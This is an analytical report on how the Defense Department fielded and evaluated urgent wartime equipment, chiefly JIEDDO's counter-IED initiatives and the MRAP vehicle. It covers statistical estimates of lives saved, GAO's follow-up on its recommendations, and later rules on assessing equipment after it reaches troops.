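A low adoption rate would not by itself show that JIEDDO chose badly. Insurgents changed their methods quickly, so a device could be useful for a year and then obsolete. A better product might replace it, or a service might already have something similar. The Army refused to take over a $19.1 million site for rehearsing searches and a $1.5 million project to add staff trained in jamming, saying it was already pursuing similar efforts. These terminations may have been sensible even if the original spending was not. JIEDDO had approved both projects without consulting the Army office that coordinated counter-IED work.

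A high adoption rate can be misleading too, because a service can adopt a device that does little good. JIEDDO's strategic plans included the percentage of initiatives that a service adopted as a performance measure. GAO classified this as an output, which describes what an organization has produced, rather than an outcome, which would show progress toward defeating IEDs. JIEDDO could also raise the percentage by funding only what the services already wanted, but it would then neglect the needs of commanders that no service was likely to meet.

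GAO recommended in 2009 that each initiative have a transition plan with expected costs, funding sources and a timeline for entering the base budget. DOD agreed, but it only partially agreed with a recommendation that JIEDDO coordinate with the services before funding an initiative, because full coordination could delay equipment that would save lives.

DOD's objection is serious, because requiring every service to agree in advance could cause more delays like the one over who would pay for the satellite radio handsets. But JIEDDO could ask a service about weight, repair costs and similar projects without giving it a veto. Much of that work could happen while the manufacturer was building the equipment.

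DOD offered its network of counter-IED training courses as an example of good coordination. JIEDDO and the services worked out the requirements together, and the project went through three reviews. It cost $521 million and covered 58 locations. In October 2009 DOD said the courses were "completing the transfer process to the Services". If DOD was using "transfer" in its usual sense, even this project still depended on war funding.

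## Statistical studies of whether urgently fielded equipment saved lives

Measuring how many lives a piece of equipment saved requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it, which a service's decision to adopt the equipment does not provide. The best-documented attempt concerns the MRAP, the mine-resistant vehicle that accounted for more than half of the urgent-needs money GAO counted. Pentagon officials credited it with saving thousands of lives, but two economists found no sign that it had saved more lives in Iraq than a much cheaper vehicle.

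### The official estimates

As Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates pushed for faster MRAP production after reading in 2007 that 300 attacks on MRAPs in Iraq had killed no Marines. In June 2011 he said the vehicles had saved "thousands of lives", according to *Gates: MRAPs save 'thousands' of troop lives* (Vanden Brook, 2011). If the attacks were independent and equally dangerous, zero deaths in 300 attacks implies with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of such attacks would kill anyone. The attack record does not show how many Marines would have died in other vehicles.

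The MRAP program office estimated that the vehicles had saved 40,000 lives, or more than 800 a month over the four years since 2007. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq over the 71 months that the economists studied, and more than half of those months came before it had many MRAPs there.

USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reported that a senior defense official conceded in 2012 that the earlier estimate was too high. The new estimate was that MRAPs had saved more than 2,000 American lives in Afghanistan. Gates said nobody could determine how many lives MRAPs had saved, but in the same statement he again put the number in the thousands.

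That October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter said that troops in an MRAP were "between nine and 14 times less likely to be killed" than troops in a Humvee, the standard light military truck. According to *Official says MRAPs made the difference in wars* (2012), investigators had examined craters, damaged trucks and wounds from real attacks. The Army had also blown up 200 MRAPs with dummies inside.

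The same article begins with the much stronger claim that MRAP occupants were up to 14 times more likely to survive. If a blast kills 14 percent of the people in a Humvee and 1 percent of those in an MRAP, death is 14 times less likely in the MRAP, but survival rises only from 86 to 99 percent.

### Attacks, miles and vehicle-months

The meaning of a death rate depends on what the deaths are divided by. Deaths per attack show how well a vehicle protects people when it comes under attack. Deaths per mile also depend on how often the vehicle comes under attack, and deaths per vehicle-month (one vehicle in a unit's possession for one month) depend on how much it is driven as well.

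Suppose a brigade has 100 MRAPs and 100 Humvees for a month. The commander sends the MRAPs on the most dangerous routes and the Humvees on quiet ones.

| | MRAPs | Humvees | How the MRAPs appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 5 | |
| Miles driven | 20,000 | 50,000 | |
| Deaths | 4 | 2 | |
| Deaths per 100 vehicle-months | 4 | 2 | Twice as deadly |
| Deaths per 10,000 miles | 2 | 0.4 | Five times as deadly |
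| Deaths per attack | 0.1 | 0.4 | Four times as safe |

If Humvees had met the same 40 attacks, 16 people would have died instead of 4, so the MRAPs saved 12 lives. The commander gave the MRAPs the most dangerous work, and this selection makes them look worse per vehicle and per mile. A comparison group must face similar danger to show what would have happened without the new equipment, but the Humvees drove the quiet routes.

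Deaths per attack give the right answer here only because the example assumes that insurgents attack both vehicles in the same way. Suppose instead that they respond to the MRAPs by using 20 of the 40 bombs against foot patrols, killing 8 soldiers. The other 20 bombs kill 2 people in MRAPs. The rate for MRAPs is still 0.1 deaths per attack, but 10 people die and the MRAPs save 6 lives instead of 12.

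Insurgents may also choose a bomb to suit the target. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*, an opinion article from November 2012, gives casualty rates of 6 percent for troops in MRAPs, 15 percent for the M1 Abrams tank and 22 percent for the Humvee with added armor. The article does not define the denominator. If these are rates per attack, the tank's rate could be higher than the MRAP's because of the shape of its hull, or because insurgents saved their largest bombs for tanks.

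### The economists' data and comparison groups

Chris Rohlfs of Syracuse University and Ryan Sullivan of the Naval Postgraduate School avoided some of these problems by counting all deaths in a unit, whether or not they happened in a vehicle. Their paper *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011) examined two changes in the Army's fleet. The Army first replaced light vehicles with medium ones, then replaced many of those with heavy ones.

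DOD required the economists to conceal the theater, the dates and the names of the vehicles. Their earlier slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2010), identify the theater as Iraq. According to the slides, the change to medium vehicles ran from late 2005 to early 2008, and the change to heavy vehicles ran from late 2007 through 2008. Rohlfs and Sullivan's *Foreign Affairs* article, *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012), gives armored Humvees as an example of medium vehicles and MRAPs as an example of heavy ones.

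They combined casualty and personnel records with an Army survey of vehicles and mileage. The survey covered about a fifth of Army units in Iraq and about a third of a typical unit's trucks. Each observation was one battalion in one month, and there were 3,673 observations from 424 units. In simplified form, their equation was:

deaths in the unit that month = a × medium vehicles + b × heavy vehicles + c × all three types together + controls + random error

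Because the equation holds the total number of vehicles constant, *a* is the change in deaths from replacing one light vehicle with a medium one. Replacing a medium vehicle with a heavy one changes deaths by *b* − *a*.

The Army sent MRAPs first to areas with especially heavy combat, so a simple comparison with other units would make the vehicles look less effective than they were. Comparing each unit before and after it received MRAPs could make them look more effective than they were, because attacks were declining across Iraq at the time. Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore compared the change in each unit's deaths with the change in nearby units that did not receive the new vehicles. If deaths fall from 4 to 1 in a unit with MRAPs and from 4 to 2 in a similar unit nearby, the estimated effect is one life saved, whereas a before-and-after comparison alone would give three.

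The equation controls for lasting differences between units and for anything that affected all units in a province in a given month. These controls cannot fully correct for cases in which a unit received MRAPs because its own missions were about to become more dangerous than its neighbors'. The economists also had to infer each unit's province from where it suffered casualties, and could not do so for 22 percent of the observations.

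### Estimated deaths and cost per life saved

Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated the cost of a three-year deployment, including transport, fuel and maintenance, at $143,000 for a light vehicle, $345,000 for a medium one and $780,000 for a heavy one. They valued a life at $7.5 million, a common figure in economic studies of how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones costs about $561,000 a month, so it has to prevent at least 0.075 deaths a month to be worth the money. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones costs about $1.21 million a month and has to prevent a further 0.161 deaths a month.

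The following estimates are for infantry units. The economists preferred the versions that adjust for differences between units.

| Adjustments | Deaths prevented per month, 100 medium vehicles in place of light | Deaths prevented per month, 100 heavy vehicles in place of light | Cost per life saved, medium in place of light | Cost per life saved, heavy in place of medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.123 | $16.2 million | $15.8 million |
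| Unit differences and a general time trend | 0.084 | 0.094 | $9.1 million | $97.8 million |
| Unit differences and monthly conditions in each province | 0.357 | 0.306 | $1.1 million | No lives saved |
| The same, plus a separate trend for each unit | 0.427 | 0.275 | $1.8 million | No lives saved |

The costs per life saved use the mileage in the survey, so they do not exactly match the rough thresholds.

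In *Foreign Affairs*, the economists wrote that the Army saved one infantry life for every seven medium vehicles it bought. Over three years, the two largest estimates in the table work out to one life for every six to eight vehicles, while the estimate of 0.084 works out to one for every 33. The article's figure therefore comes from the favorable end of the range.

All these estimates are imprecise. In the version that adjusts for monthly conditions in each province, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.73 fewer deaths a month to 0.12 more for heavy vehicles, and from 0.79 fewer to 0.08 more for medium vehicles. With intervals this wide, failing to find a difference between the two types is weak evidence that they were equally good.

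The main reason is that deaths were rare. Infantry units in the sample averaged 0.048 deaths a month over 815 observations, or about 39 deaths in total. They had an average of 52 medium vehicles each, so an estimate of 0.357 implies that infantry deaths would have been about five times as high if those vehicles had been light. That is possible, but it is a very large effect to infer from so few deaths.

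The sample also seems to have been unusually safe. By the same arithmetic, it contains about 130 deaths across all types of unit. The Army lost roughly 2,400 soldiers in Iraq over the period, so a representative fifth of its units would have lost about 480. The survey may have covered too many months or units with little fighting. Either would tend to make armor look less valuable than it was for the Army as a whole.

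Artillery, engineer and military police units showed a pattern similar to the infantry's, while administrative and support units gained little or nothing. In armored and cavalry units, most estimates linked heavy vehicles to more deaths. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggested that these units had used the new trucks in place of tanks and other tracked vehicles.

Rohlfs and Sullivan's calculations suggest that timing mattered a great deal. The average medium vehicle belonged to a unit that had 0.443 days with a death or combat injury in the month, compared with 0.101 for the average heavy vehicle, because most heavy vehicles arrived after the worst fighting. When Rohlfs and Sullivan multiplied the heavy vehicles' effect by four to represent typical conditions, the cost per infantry life saved fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well below their threshold. They called this "very suggestive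 evidence" that MRAPs would have been highly cost-effective in a more intense period, although the *Foreign Affairs* article does not include the calculation. If they were right, DOD lost much of the MRAP's value in Iraq by delivering it late.

### Why the official and academic estimates differ

The largest disagreement is about what would have happened without MRAPs. Rohlfs and Sullivan inferred that the program office had reached its estimate of 40,000 lives saved by counting everyone inside every attacked MRAP. That method would assume that each attack would have killed everyone in any other vehicle, but most attacks in Iraq killed nobody, even before MRAPs arrived.

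Suppose attacks involved 40,000 people in MRAPs. If 5 percent of them would have died in Humvees and 0.5 percent died in MRAPs, the MRAPs saved 1,800 lives. The estimate for the same attacks could therefore be 1,800 or 40,000, depending on the assumed death rate in Humvees.

The comparison vehicle also matters, because an MRAP could be far safer than a light Humvee but only somewhat safer than an armored one. Carter compared MRAPs with "a Humvee", and the article quoting him describes one with a flat, unarmored bottom. Rohlfs and Sullivan examined what an MRAP added to a fleet that already had medium armor.

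Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had campaigned for MRAPs, criticized the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan for relying on a "narrow data set", according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). He wanted researchers to compare casualties attack by attack. In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), Rohlfs and Sullivan agreed that an MRAP was safer once a bomb went off, but objected that Gayl's method ignored possible changes in behavior. Insurgents might attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers in safer vehicles might take more risks. These concerns are reasonable, but the economists offered little direct evidence of such changes apart from armored and cavalry units' changed use of vehicles.

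The two sides were also describing different wars. The Pentagon's estimate of 2,000 lives saved is for Afghanistan, where many troops used a newer MRAP designed for rough terrain, so it does not show that MRAPs were worth their cost in Iraq. The economists studied only Army units in Iraq, so their results cannot refute the Pentagon's estimate, and they acknowledged in their reply that MRAPs might be cost-effective elsewhere.

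Outsiders cannot check the official figure. Bertuca (2012) reported in *MRAP Money* that, according to a program office spokeswoman, the economists had not seen the office's classified data from hundreds of tests and from the field. About 2,000 American troops had died in Afghanistan by August 2012, according to Diplomatic Courier, so the official figure implies that deaths would have roughly doubled without MRAPs. That is believable for a war in which homemade bombs caused more than half of American deaths, but it depends on a death rate for other vehicles that DOD has not published.

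There is strong evidence, which even the vehicle's critics accepted, that MRAPs protected their occupants better in an explosion, but the evidence on how many lives this saved is much weaker.

### How JIEDDO measured its own results

JIEDDO's work was harder to evaluate because it funded hundreds of initiatives at once. In July 2010 GAO reported that JIEDDO was measuring how quickly it answered urgent requests, the quality of the proposals it received and the share of its initiatives it had finished assessing. None of these measured whether bombs were killing fewer people. JIEDDO officials said they could not establish a statistical causal link between their work and trends in bombings.

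At the request of a general in Iraq, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for DOD, compared bomb incidents before and after one initiative meant to reduce attacks. Incidents had increased in the areas where troops used it. JIEDDO had the data but did not analyze them, and its officials told GAO this was because the data would not demonstrate effectiveness.

The increase could have occurred even if the initiative was working. Attacks may have been rising everywhere, or commanders may have chosen areas where they expected more of them. Better detection could also have raised the count if it included bombs that troops found before they exploded. Comparing these areas with similar areas without the initiative could have helped to separate these explanations. But even with good statistical methods, an organization that analyzes only favorable results will overestimate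 its success.

JIEDDO later abandoned the measures in its 2009–2010 plan because it decided they were not relevant to its goals. It adopted 230 new ones in January 2012, too late for GAO to evaluate in its February report. By August 2014, JIEDDO had an evaluation division, and its analysts were working with units in the field on plans for collecting data. GAO also reported that JIEDDO's assessments showed a better ratio of proven to unproven initiatives. This ratio is more useful than a count of completed assessments, but it does not show the initiatives' combined effect on casualties. GAO closed a separate recommendation on outcome goals and measures of effectiveness as not implemented because changes ordered by Congress had overtaken JIEDDO's planning.

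Even with better procedures, someone had to be in the field to collect the data. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016) found that JIEDDO's successor could not show whether eight of its initiatives worked. The report said this was because the Joint Staff had not made sure that the services and commands assessed the equipment on time, and because troop reductions had led the Army's testers to stop collecting data in the theater.

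### Records to keep from the first day

Analysts can recover some information years later, such as the date of a soldier's death, but usually not where a truck drove on a day when nothing happened. Without those routes, they cannot calculate how much danger the truck faced. A study of lives saved would need at least the following records.

| Record | Use | Difficulty in the MRAP evidence |
|---|---|---|
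| Date each vehicle reached a unit, and later transfers | Shows which units had the new equipment | The Army's totals left out some MRAPs |
| Mileage and routes of every vehicle | Allows rates per mile on similar routes | Soldiers did not record mileage accurately |
| Every attack, including harmless ones, with the size of the bomb and the number of people in the vehicle | Allows rates per attack | DOD's data were classified |
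| Every death and injury in the unit, with the place and whether the person was in a vehicle | Shows whether attacks moved to foot patrols | The economists often had to guess a unit's location |
| Why each unit received the equipment when it did | Shows how selection could bias the results | Units in heavy combat generally came first |
| The same information for units still waiting | Provides a comparison group | The economists had only a sample of units |

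The databases that GAO audited had no information on effectiveness, and adding a field for it would not have been enough to show whether equipment saved lives. Most of the records needed for a statistical study describe exposure to danger and units without the equipment, which a file on a single request would not normally contain. GAO also found that JIEDDO did not require its initiatives to include, from the design stage, a way of collecting feedback, and that troops in combat gave collecting it a low priority. Automatic mileage recorders would have done some of this work for them.

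Even with complete records, it might take a long time to determine whether a new vehicle saved lives. Suppose battalions with the old vehicle average 0.05 deaths a month, close to the infantry average in the economists' sample, and the new vehicle halves that rate. A study would need about 940 battalion-months in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is roughly 80 battalions with the new vehicle and 80 without it for a year. If deaths were a quarter as common, as in the calmer period when MRAPs arrived, the study would need about four times as many battalion-months. It would need even more in practice because one bomb can kill several people. Counting injuries as well as deaths would reduce the time needed, since injuries are more common.

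DOD could also have made the comparison fairer without delaying any deliveries. Some units had to wait while vehicles were in short supply, so commanders could have sent the first ones to the units in greatest danger, then drawn lots among units with equally urgent needs. The units still waiting would have formed a comparison group, and any initial differences between them and the units chosen by lot would have been due to chance.

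## Follow-up on the recommendations: new rules and evidence of their use

On urgent needs, GAO mainly recommended that DOD assign responsibilities clearly, keep better records, speed up funding and create a way to report whether equipment had met the need. It did not recommend controlled comparisons between units. GAO lists 17 of the 18 recommendations in its three main reports as implemented. It closed most of them because DOD had issued new rules, which does not show that officials followed them.

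### The status of the 18 recommendations

Most of the evidence that GAO cited comes from a few documents:

- a manual and an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both dated January 2012, for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), then the military's joint process for deciding what equipment it needed
- Directive 5000.71 of August 2012, which sets DOD's overall policy on urgent needs
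- Instruction 5000.02, DOD's main acquisition procedures, with an enclosure on urgent needs in the interim version of November 2013 and the reissue of January 2015
- a May 2013 report in which DOD described its urgent processes to Congress.

| Report | Recommendation, shortened | Status | Main evidence GAO cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Say who is accountable for each phase | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, JCIDS instruction, Instruction 5000.02 |
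| 2010 | Add rapid acquisition authority to the guidance | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, Instruction 5000.02 |
| 2010 | Set standards for recording milestones and update the databases | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, report to Congress |
| 2010 | Create a formal channel for feedback on fielded equipment | Implemented | JCIDS manual, Directive 5000.71, Instruction 5000.02 |
| 2010 | Mention the urgent processes in the main acquisition rules | Implemented | Instruction 5000.02, Directive 5000.71 |
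| 2010 | Set separate Army performance standards for different types of request | Not implemented | Partial update of an Army regulation |
| 2010 | Train Army officers to write urgent requests | Implemented | JCIDS manual |
| 2010 | Name an office to recommend use of rapid acquisition authority | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, November 2013 memo |
| 2010 | Create an executive council for funding decisions | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, report to Congress, Instruction 5000.02 |
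| 2011 | Issue baseline policy for all urgent needs | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, Instruction 5000.02 |
| 2011 | Define terms and responsibilities for every phase | Implemented | JCIDS instruction, Directive 5000.71, Instruction 5000.02 |
| 2011 | Name a focal point with tools for tracking and feedback | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, JCIDS instruction, Instruction 5000.02 |
| 2011 | Have DOD's components set minimum processes for each phase | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, Instruction 5000.02 |
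| 2011 | Evaluate options for merging offices | Implemented | Two internal reviews, Directive 5000.71 |
| 2012 | Speed up the purchase of off-the-shelf products | Implemented | Directive 5000.71 |
| 2012 | Find early funding for laboratories and engineering centers | Implemented | Report to Congress, September 2013 funding guidance |
| 2012 | Require regular communication with combatant commands | Implemented | Directive 5000.71, DOD's account of its practice |
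| 2012 | Require a decision memo for every project | Implemented | Report to Congress, JCIDS instruction |

Directive 5000.71 is part of the evidence for 14 of the 17 implemented recommendations. Many of the recommendations depend on officials following this same document, so they do not amount to 17 separate improvements.

GAO closed its recommendation on early funding as implemented, though its note gives no evidence that any laboratories received money sooner. Laboratories and engineering centers relied on other organizations for money, and some had started work late because of it. DOD's answer was a special fund for joint urgent needs, which already existed in law. According to GAO, DOD requested $70 million for the fund for fiscal year 2015, but the defense authorization act provided nothing. GAO also cited the September 2013 guidance, which gave joint urgent needs priority when officials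 asked to redirect money from other purposes. The guidance may well have helped some laboratories.

GAO closed only one recommendation as not implemented. It called for the Army to set different performance standards for different types of request, such as those for shortages of existing equipment and those for new capabilities. The Army partly addressed this by updating one regulation, but it put off related changes until DOD had published the revised Instruction 5000.02.

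Separate standards matter because nearly all of the Army's requests were for equipment it already had. Suppose the Army answers 97 requests for existing equipment in 30 days each and 3 requests for new equipment in 400 days each. The average would be about 41 days, and a manager who saw only that figure would not know that the new equipment had taken more than a year.

### Tracking and record-keeping

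After finding the databases unreliable in 2010, GAO asked DOD to "develop and implement" standards for documenting milestones and to update the databases.

GAO closed this recommendation based on the duties in Directive 5000.71. The directive created the Warfighter Senior Integration Group, a standing committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The director of JRAC must report to this group on the funding, contracting, delivery, performance, training, fielding and upkeep of urgently needed equipment. DOD also told Congress in May 2013 that it tracked milestones through reports from several organizations, and that JRAC kept track of the status of urgent needs.

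This was progress on responsibility, because a named official now had to inform a senior group about performance as well as delivery. But the note doesn't cover whether the dates had become more accurate or whether staff had updated the databases. JRAC could also still have depended on incomplete records from other organizations.

GAO also reported that DOD said the services' acquisition offices routinely posted the status of their projects on a website that JRAC managed, and that staff used the site to brief senior leaders. This describes actual practice, and the postings would have helped Central Command follow other organizations' work. However, the account is DOD's own, and project status mainly concerns progress toward delivery.

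### The 90-day assessment

The JCIDS documents of January 2012 contain the most specific rule on feedback. According to GAO, the "original requirement sponsor" must assess any rapidly fielded equipment within 90 calendar days of initial fielding. This term means the organization that stated the need, not the sponsor that JRAC assigns to pay for the equipment and deliver it. GAO attributes the rule to the JCIDS manual in one status note and to the accompanying instruction in another.

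The assessment has to compare the equipment with the original request and help officials decide whether to keep it, continue supporting it or try something else. The requester puts the result in one of three categories:

- failure or limited success
- success, for a limited duration
- success, with an enduring requirement.

These categories correspond fairly closely to the three possible outcomes for urgent equipment. Normally, a failure would lead to termination or a different solution, a limited need would lead to temporary funding, and an enduring need would lead to a program of record. The categories therefore link the decision about the equipment's future to a judgment of whether it worked, unlike the rules that GAO reviewed in 2011.

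The first category is too broad, though. It would probably include the Razorback mower, which its operators said they could do without. It would probably also include the Angel Fire aircraft, which could watch an area only in daylight, even if daytime surveillance was valuable enough to keep. No category covers cases in which it is too early to tell. A unit that had used its equipment only twice would still have to choose one of the three results, so the written explanation would matter more than the category.

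### Who has to report

In 2007 the combatant commands and the services each argued that the other should provide feedback on joint equipment. The 90-day rule largely matches the services' position, because a command usually states a joint need and therefore has to judge the result. GAO had recommended in 2010 that the services do the reporting, but it accepted the new arrangement.

The services still had to do some of the evaluation. The 2013 version of Instruction 5000.02 required the program manager and the responsible DOD component to conduct a post-fielding assessment, using feedback from users or from other parts of the department. GAO reported that the 2015 version required this assessment for everything DOD fielded as an urgent need and that the component had to work with the original requester.

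A similar division of work could have settled the 2007 dispute. Two assessments from organizations with different interests are harder to bias than one, if somebody compares them.

### What 90 days can reveal

Ninety days is long enough to discover many serious problems. The Razorback's operators found its main faults within about two months. An assessment of Angel Fire would have been due around December 2007, about a year before its users withdrew their request.

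The deadline also suits the budget cycle. If equipment has two years of temporary funding, a service that wants to move it into the base budget has to start planning about three months after delivery, when a 90-day assessment would be ready.

However, the 90 days begin at initial fielding, when only the first units have the equipment. Some of that time goes to training. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 days of vehicle use, and the first unit has 10 vehicles. If training takes 30 days, the unit has at most 600 vehicle-days of use before its report is due. The chance that it sees no fault in that time is about 55 percent:

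e^(−600/1,000) = e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

In a fleet of 500 vehicles in daily use, the same fault would appear about once every two days. A favorable assessment at 90 days is therefore weak evidence about uncommon faults.

Some conditions may not occur during the assessment period. A jammer that overheats in summer could pass an assessment in January. Insurgents may need longer than three months to notice a new device and change their methods, so early results can overstate how well a device will work a year later.

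The 90-day deadline is also far too short for estimating lives saved. The earlier MRAP example required 940 battalion-months of data per group. To collect that much in 90 days, DOD would need more than 300 battalions with the vehicle and as many without it.

A second assessment after a year would catch more of these problems. The first would still be useful because it could stop a bad purchase before most of the order arrived.

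### Evidence that officials followed the rules

GAO's published notes on tracking and feedback cite policies and DOD's own statements. They do not show how many assessments officials completed, how many were late or how many changed a decision. Policies and statements were a fair basis for closing the feedback recommendation, because GAO had asked DOD only to develop a formal channel, and a written rule can establish one. They are a weaker basis for closing the recommendation on milestones, in which GAO explicitly asked DOD to implement its standards.

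To measure compliance with the 90-day rule, DOD would need only a complete list of equipment fielded for urgent needs and the dates each item was first fielded and assessed. The share assessed on time is the number of items assessed within 90 days of fielding divided by the number fielded at least 90 days ago. The list would probably be the hardest part, as it was in GAO's 2012 review.

The 2016 Inspector General audit of counter-IED projects gives some evidence of noncompliance. It found that JIEDDO's successor still lacked timely assessments of some initiatives more than four years after the 90-day rule appeared. The audit covered only one organization's projects, so it does not give a compliance rate for all urgent needs.

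The audit shows that the rule failed in some cases and suggests why. The rule required a command to report, but the Joint Staff had not made sure that it did. The rule also relied on people being available in the field to gather the evidence, and they became less available as the wars wound down.

### Instruction 5000.81

At the end of 2019, the Department of Defense (DOD) moved its acquisition rules for urgent needs from an enclosure in Instruction 5000.02 to a separate document, Instruction 5000.81, *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019). The new instruction covers equipment that DOD can field in less than two years, with limits of $525 million for research, development and testing and $3.065 billion for procurement, in fiscal year 2020 dollars.

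Planning for the assessment after deployment now begins early. If a request does not state clearly what the equipment must do, the program manager must work with the intended users to set measurable performance thresholds. These should make it much easier for testers to judge the equipment later. The acquisition strategy must include preliminary plans for assessing performance, and the program manager presents a plan for the post-deployment assessment at the production decision.

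The instruction allows equipment to reach troops with known faults. The official who approves the program decides, after consulting users, which faults the developers must fix first and which risks are acceptable. Components must also consider partial solutions if they cannot deliver the full capability within two years. Angel Fire, with its daytime sensors, could have qualified as a partial solution.

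After deployment, the program manager must work with the requesting component to arrange an assessment. Testers should carry it out in the field if practical. Otherwise, the program manager may rely on feedback from users or other components. The paragraph sets no deadline and has no equivalent of the three JCIDS categories. The official who approves production determines "when assessments of fielded capabilities are required", which seems to leave the timing to be decided case by case.

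| Rule | Who assesses | When |
|---|---|---|
| JCIDS documents, 2012 | The original requester | Within 90 days of initial fielding |
| Directive 5000.71, 2012 and 2022 | Combatant commanders, under the Chairman's procedures | No date given |
| Instruction 5000.02, 2013 and 2015 | The program manager or component, with users or the requester | After deployment |
| Instruction 5000.81, 2019 | The program manager, with the requesting component | After deployment |

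Instruction 5000.81 has stronger rules for deciding the equipment's future. Within a year of the start of operations and support, the component must appoint an official to analyze what should be done with it. The official must consider the equipment's performance, mishap data, long-term needs, and what else the component owns or plans to buy. The official then recommends disposal, continued support for the current operation, or transition to a program of record.

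The new process fixes several weaknesses in the older rules. It applies to every urgent program, whereas the Army's process covered only nominated equipment. Temporary support can continue, but the component must decide again and document the decision at least every two years. For joint needs, JRAC and the Joint Staff receive the final decision.

The instruction sets a one-year deadline for appointing the official but no fixed time for completing the analysis. The head of the component then has four months from the recommendation to record a decision. If the component appoints the official 12 months after support begins and the analysis takes 6 months, the decision could come at 22 months. Waiting that long before planning for the base budget could leave the equipment dependent on temporary money for almost another two years. The instruction does say that officials should decide as early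 as feasible, so a component could act much sooner.

### Changes to the requirements system since 2022

In October 2022, DOD reissued Directive 5000.71, *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs*, its overall policy on urgent needs. The new version keeps the main duties on feedback. The Chairman must establish procedures for combatant commanders to assess whether rapidly fielded equipment is sufficient, and the Warfighter Senior Integration Group must ensure timely feedback on performance. JRAC must still keep the group informed.

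The directive gives these duties less prominence than delivery. It divides the response to an urgent need into three steps: validating the need, identifying a solution and executing it. The last step extends through training and fielding, and none of the three includes an assessment. The original directive from the Department of Defense (2012) also used three steps. In the 2022 version, the short list of combatant commanders' responsibilities includes assessing urgent needs but not the equipment acquired to meet them. A commander would have to look to the Chairman's procedures for that duty.

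The rules on requirements changed much more in 2025. A memo of August 20 ordered the immediate abolition of JCIDS, according to *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), from the legal publication Inside Government Contracts. Critics had called the system too slow and rigid, and DOD replaced it with an approach that ranks the military's most important operational problems and ties them to funding. The memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, uses DOD's newer name, the Department of War. Its aims include identifying the joint force's top needs faster and involving industry earlier.

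Ending JCIDS left the 90-day deadline in doubt, because it came from JCIDS documents and neither the 2022 directive nor Instruction 5000.81 contains one. The directive and the instruction both state the wider duty to assess fielded equipment, so that duty does not depend on JCIDS in the same way.

There is good evidence that this duty survived the August memo. On December 9, 2025, the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reissued Instruction 5000.81 for the Air Force and Space Force with the full text of the assessment rule. It added that the plan for supporting equipment must include guidance on continuous monitoring and evaluation, "not just a disposition analysis after one year". This goes further than the DOD-wide rule and would help catch faults that a single early assessment misses.

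The same reissue still requires the Joint Staff to validate joint urgent needs under JCIDS, although DOD had ordered an end to that system nearly four months earlier. Because the Air Force reprints DOD's instructions word for word, the outdated reference shows that DOD had not yet updated its urgent-needs rules to match the new requirements system.

In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense issued a memo ordering a transformation of the whole acquisition system to deliver weapons faster. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the memo directs the department to reduce oversight of testing and simplify testing requirements. The Air Force reissued the assessment rule about a month later, so the memo did not immediately end the duty to conduct assessments.

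### GAO's reviews of weapons testing in 2025 and 2026

GAO published that testing review in December 2025, after an audit that began in August 2023. It compared DOD's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product and getting feedback from users throughout.

DOD's policies said that testing for the urgent pathway should generally include users' feedback to improve the equipment's design and the way troops use it. GAO found no similar language for the two pathways that account for most spending on weapons. However, the policies did not specify how testers should routinely obtain this feedback, so an urgent program could comply by asking a few soldiers once.

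GAO recommended that test plans include user agreements, which set out a process for continuing feedback. DOD already requires such agreements in its software pathway, where they also specify who decides which features users need and whether a product is ready. DOD partially agreed with the department-wide recommendation and accepted that its policy did not specify how and when testers should seek feedback. The Army and Air Force agreed with the equivalent recommendations for their own policies. The Navy disagreed because its policy already directed programs to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this was not the same as an agreement on continuing feedback.

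GAO's point is reasonable, since consulting operators when planning a test does not guarantee that anyone will ask them again. But the review looked mainly at written policies and at eight programs under development. Its examples include long-term projects such as the Ford-class aircraft carrier and a future Army assault aircraft. The review therefore provides evidence about rules for collecting feedback, but not about how many urgent programs completed a field assessment. GAO also did not assess the effects of the November memo, which came out after GAO had sent DOD a draft.

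The next review examined the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing across the department and is supposed to check much of this work. Under Instruction 5000.81, the director monitors all urgent programs and selects some for closer oversight. The director must approve the selected programs' plans for assessment after deployment, while the services approve the plans for the rest. The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)* also lists the director's approval duty in its summary of DOD's testing rules.

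In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to reduce its staff and eliminate work that the law did not require. The cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

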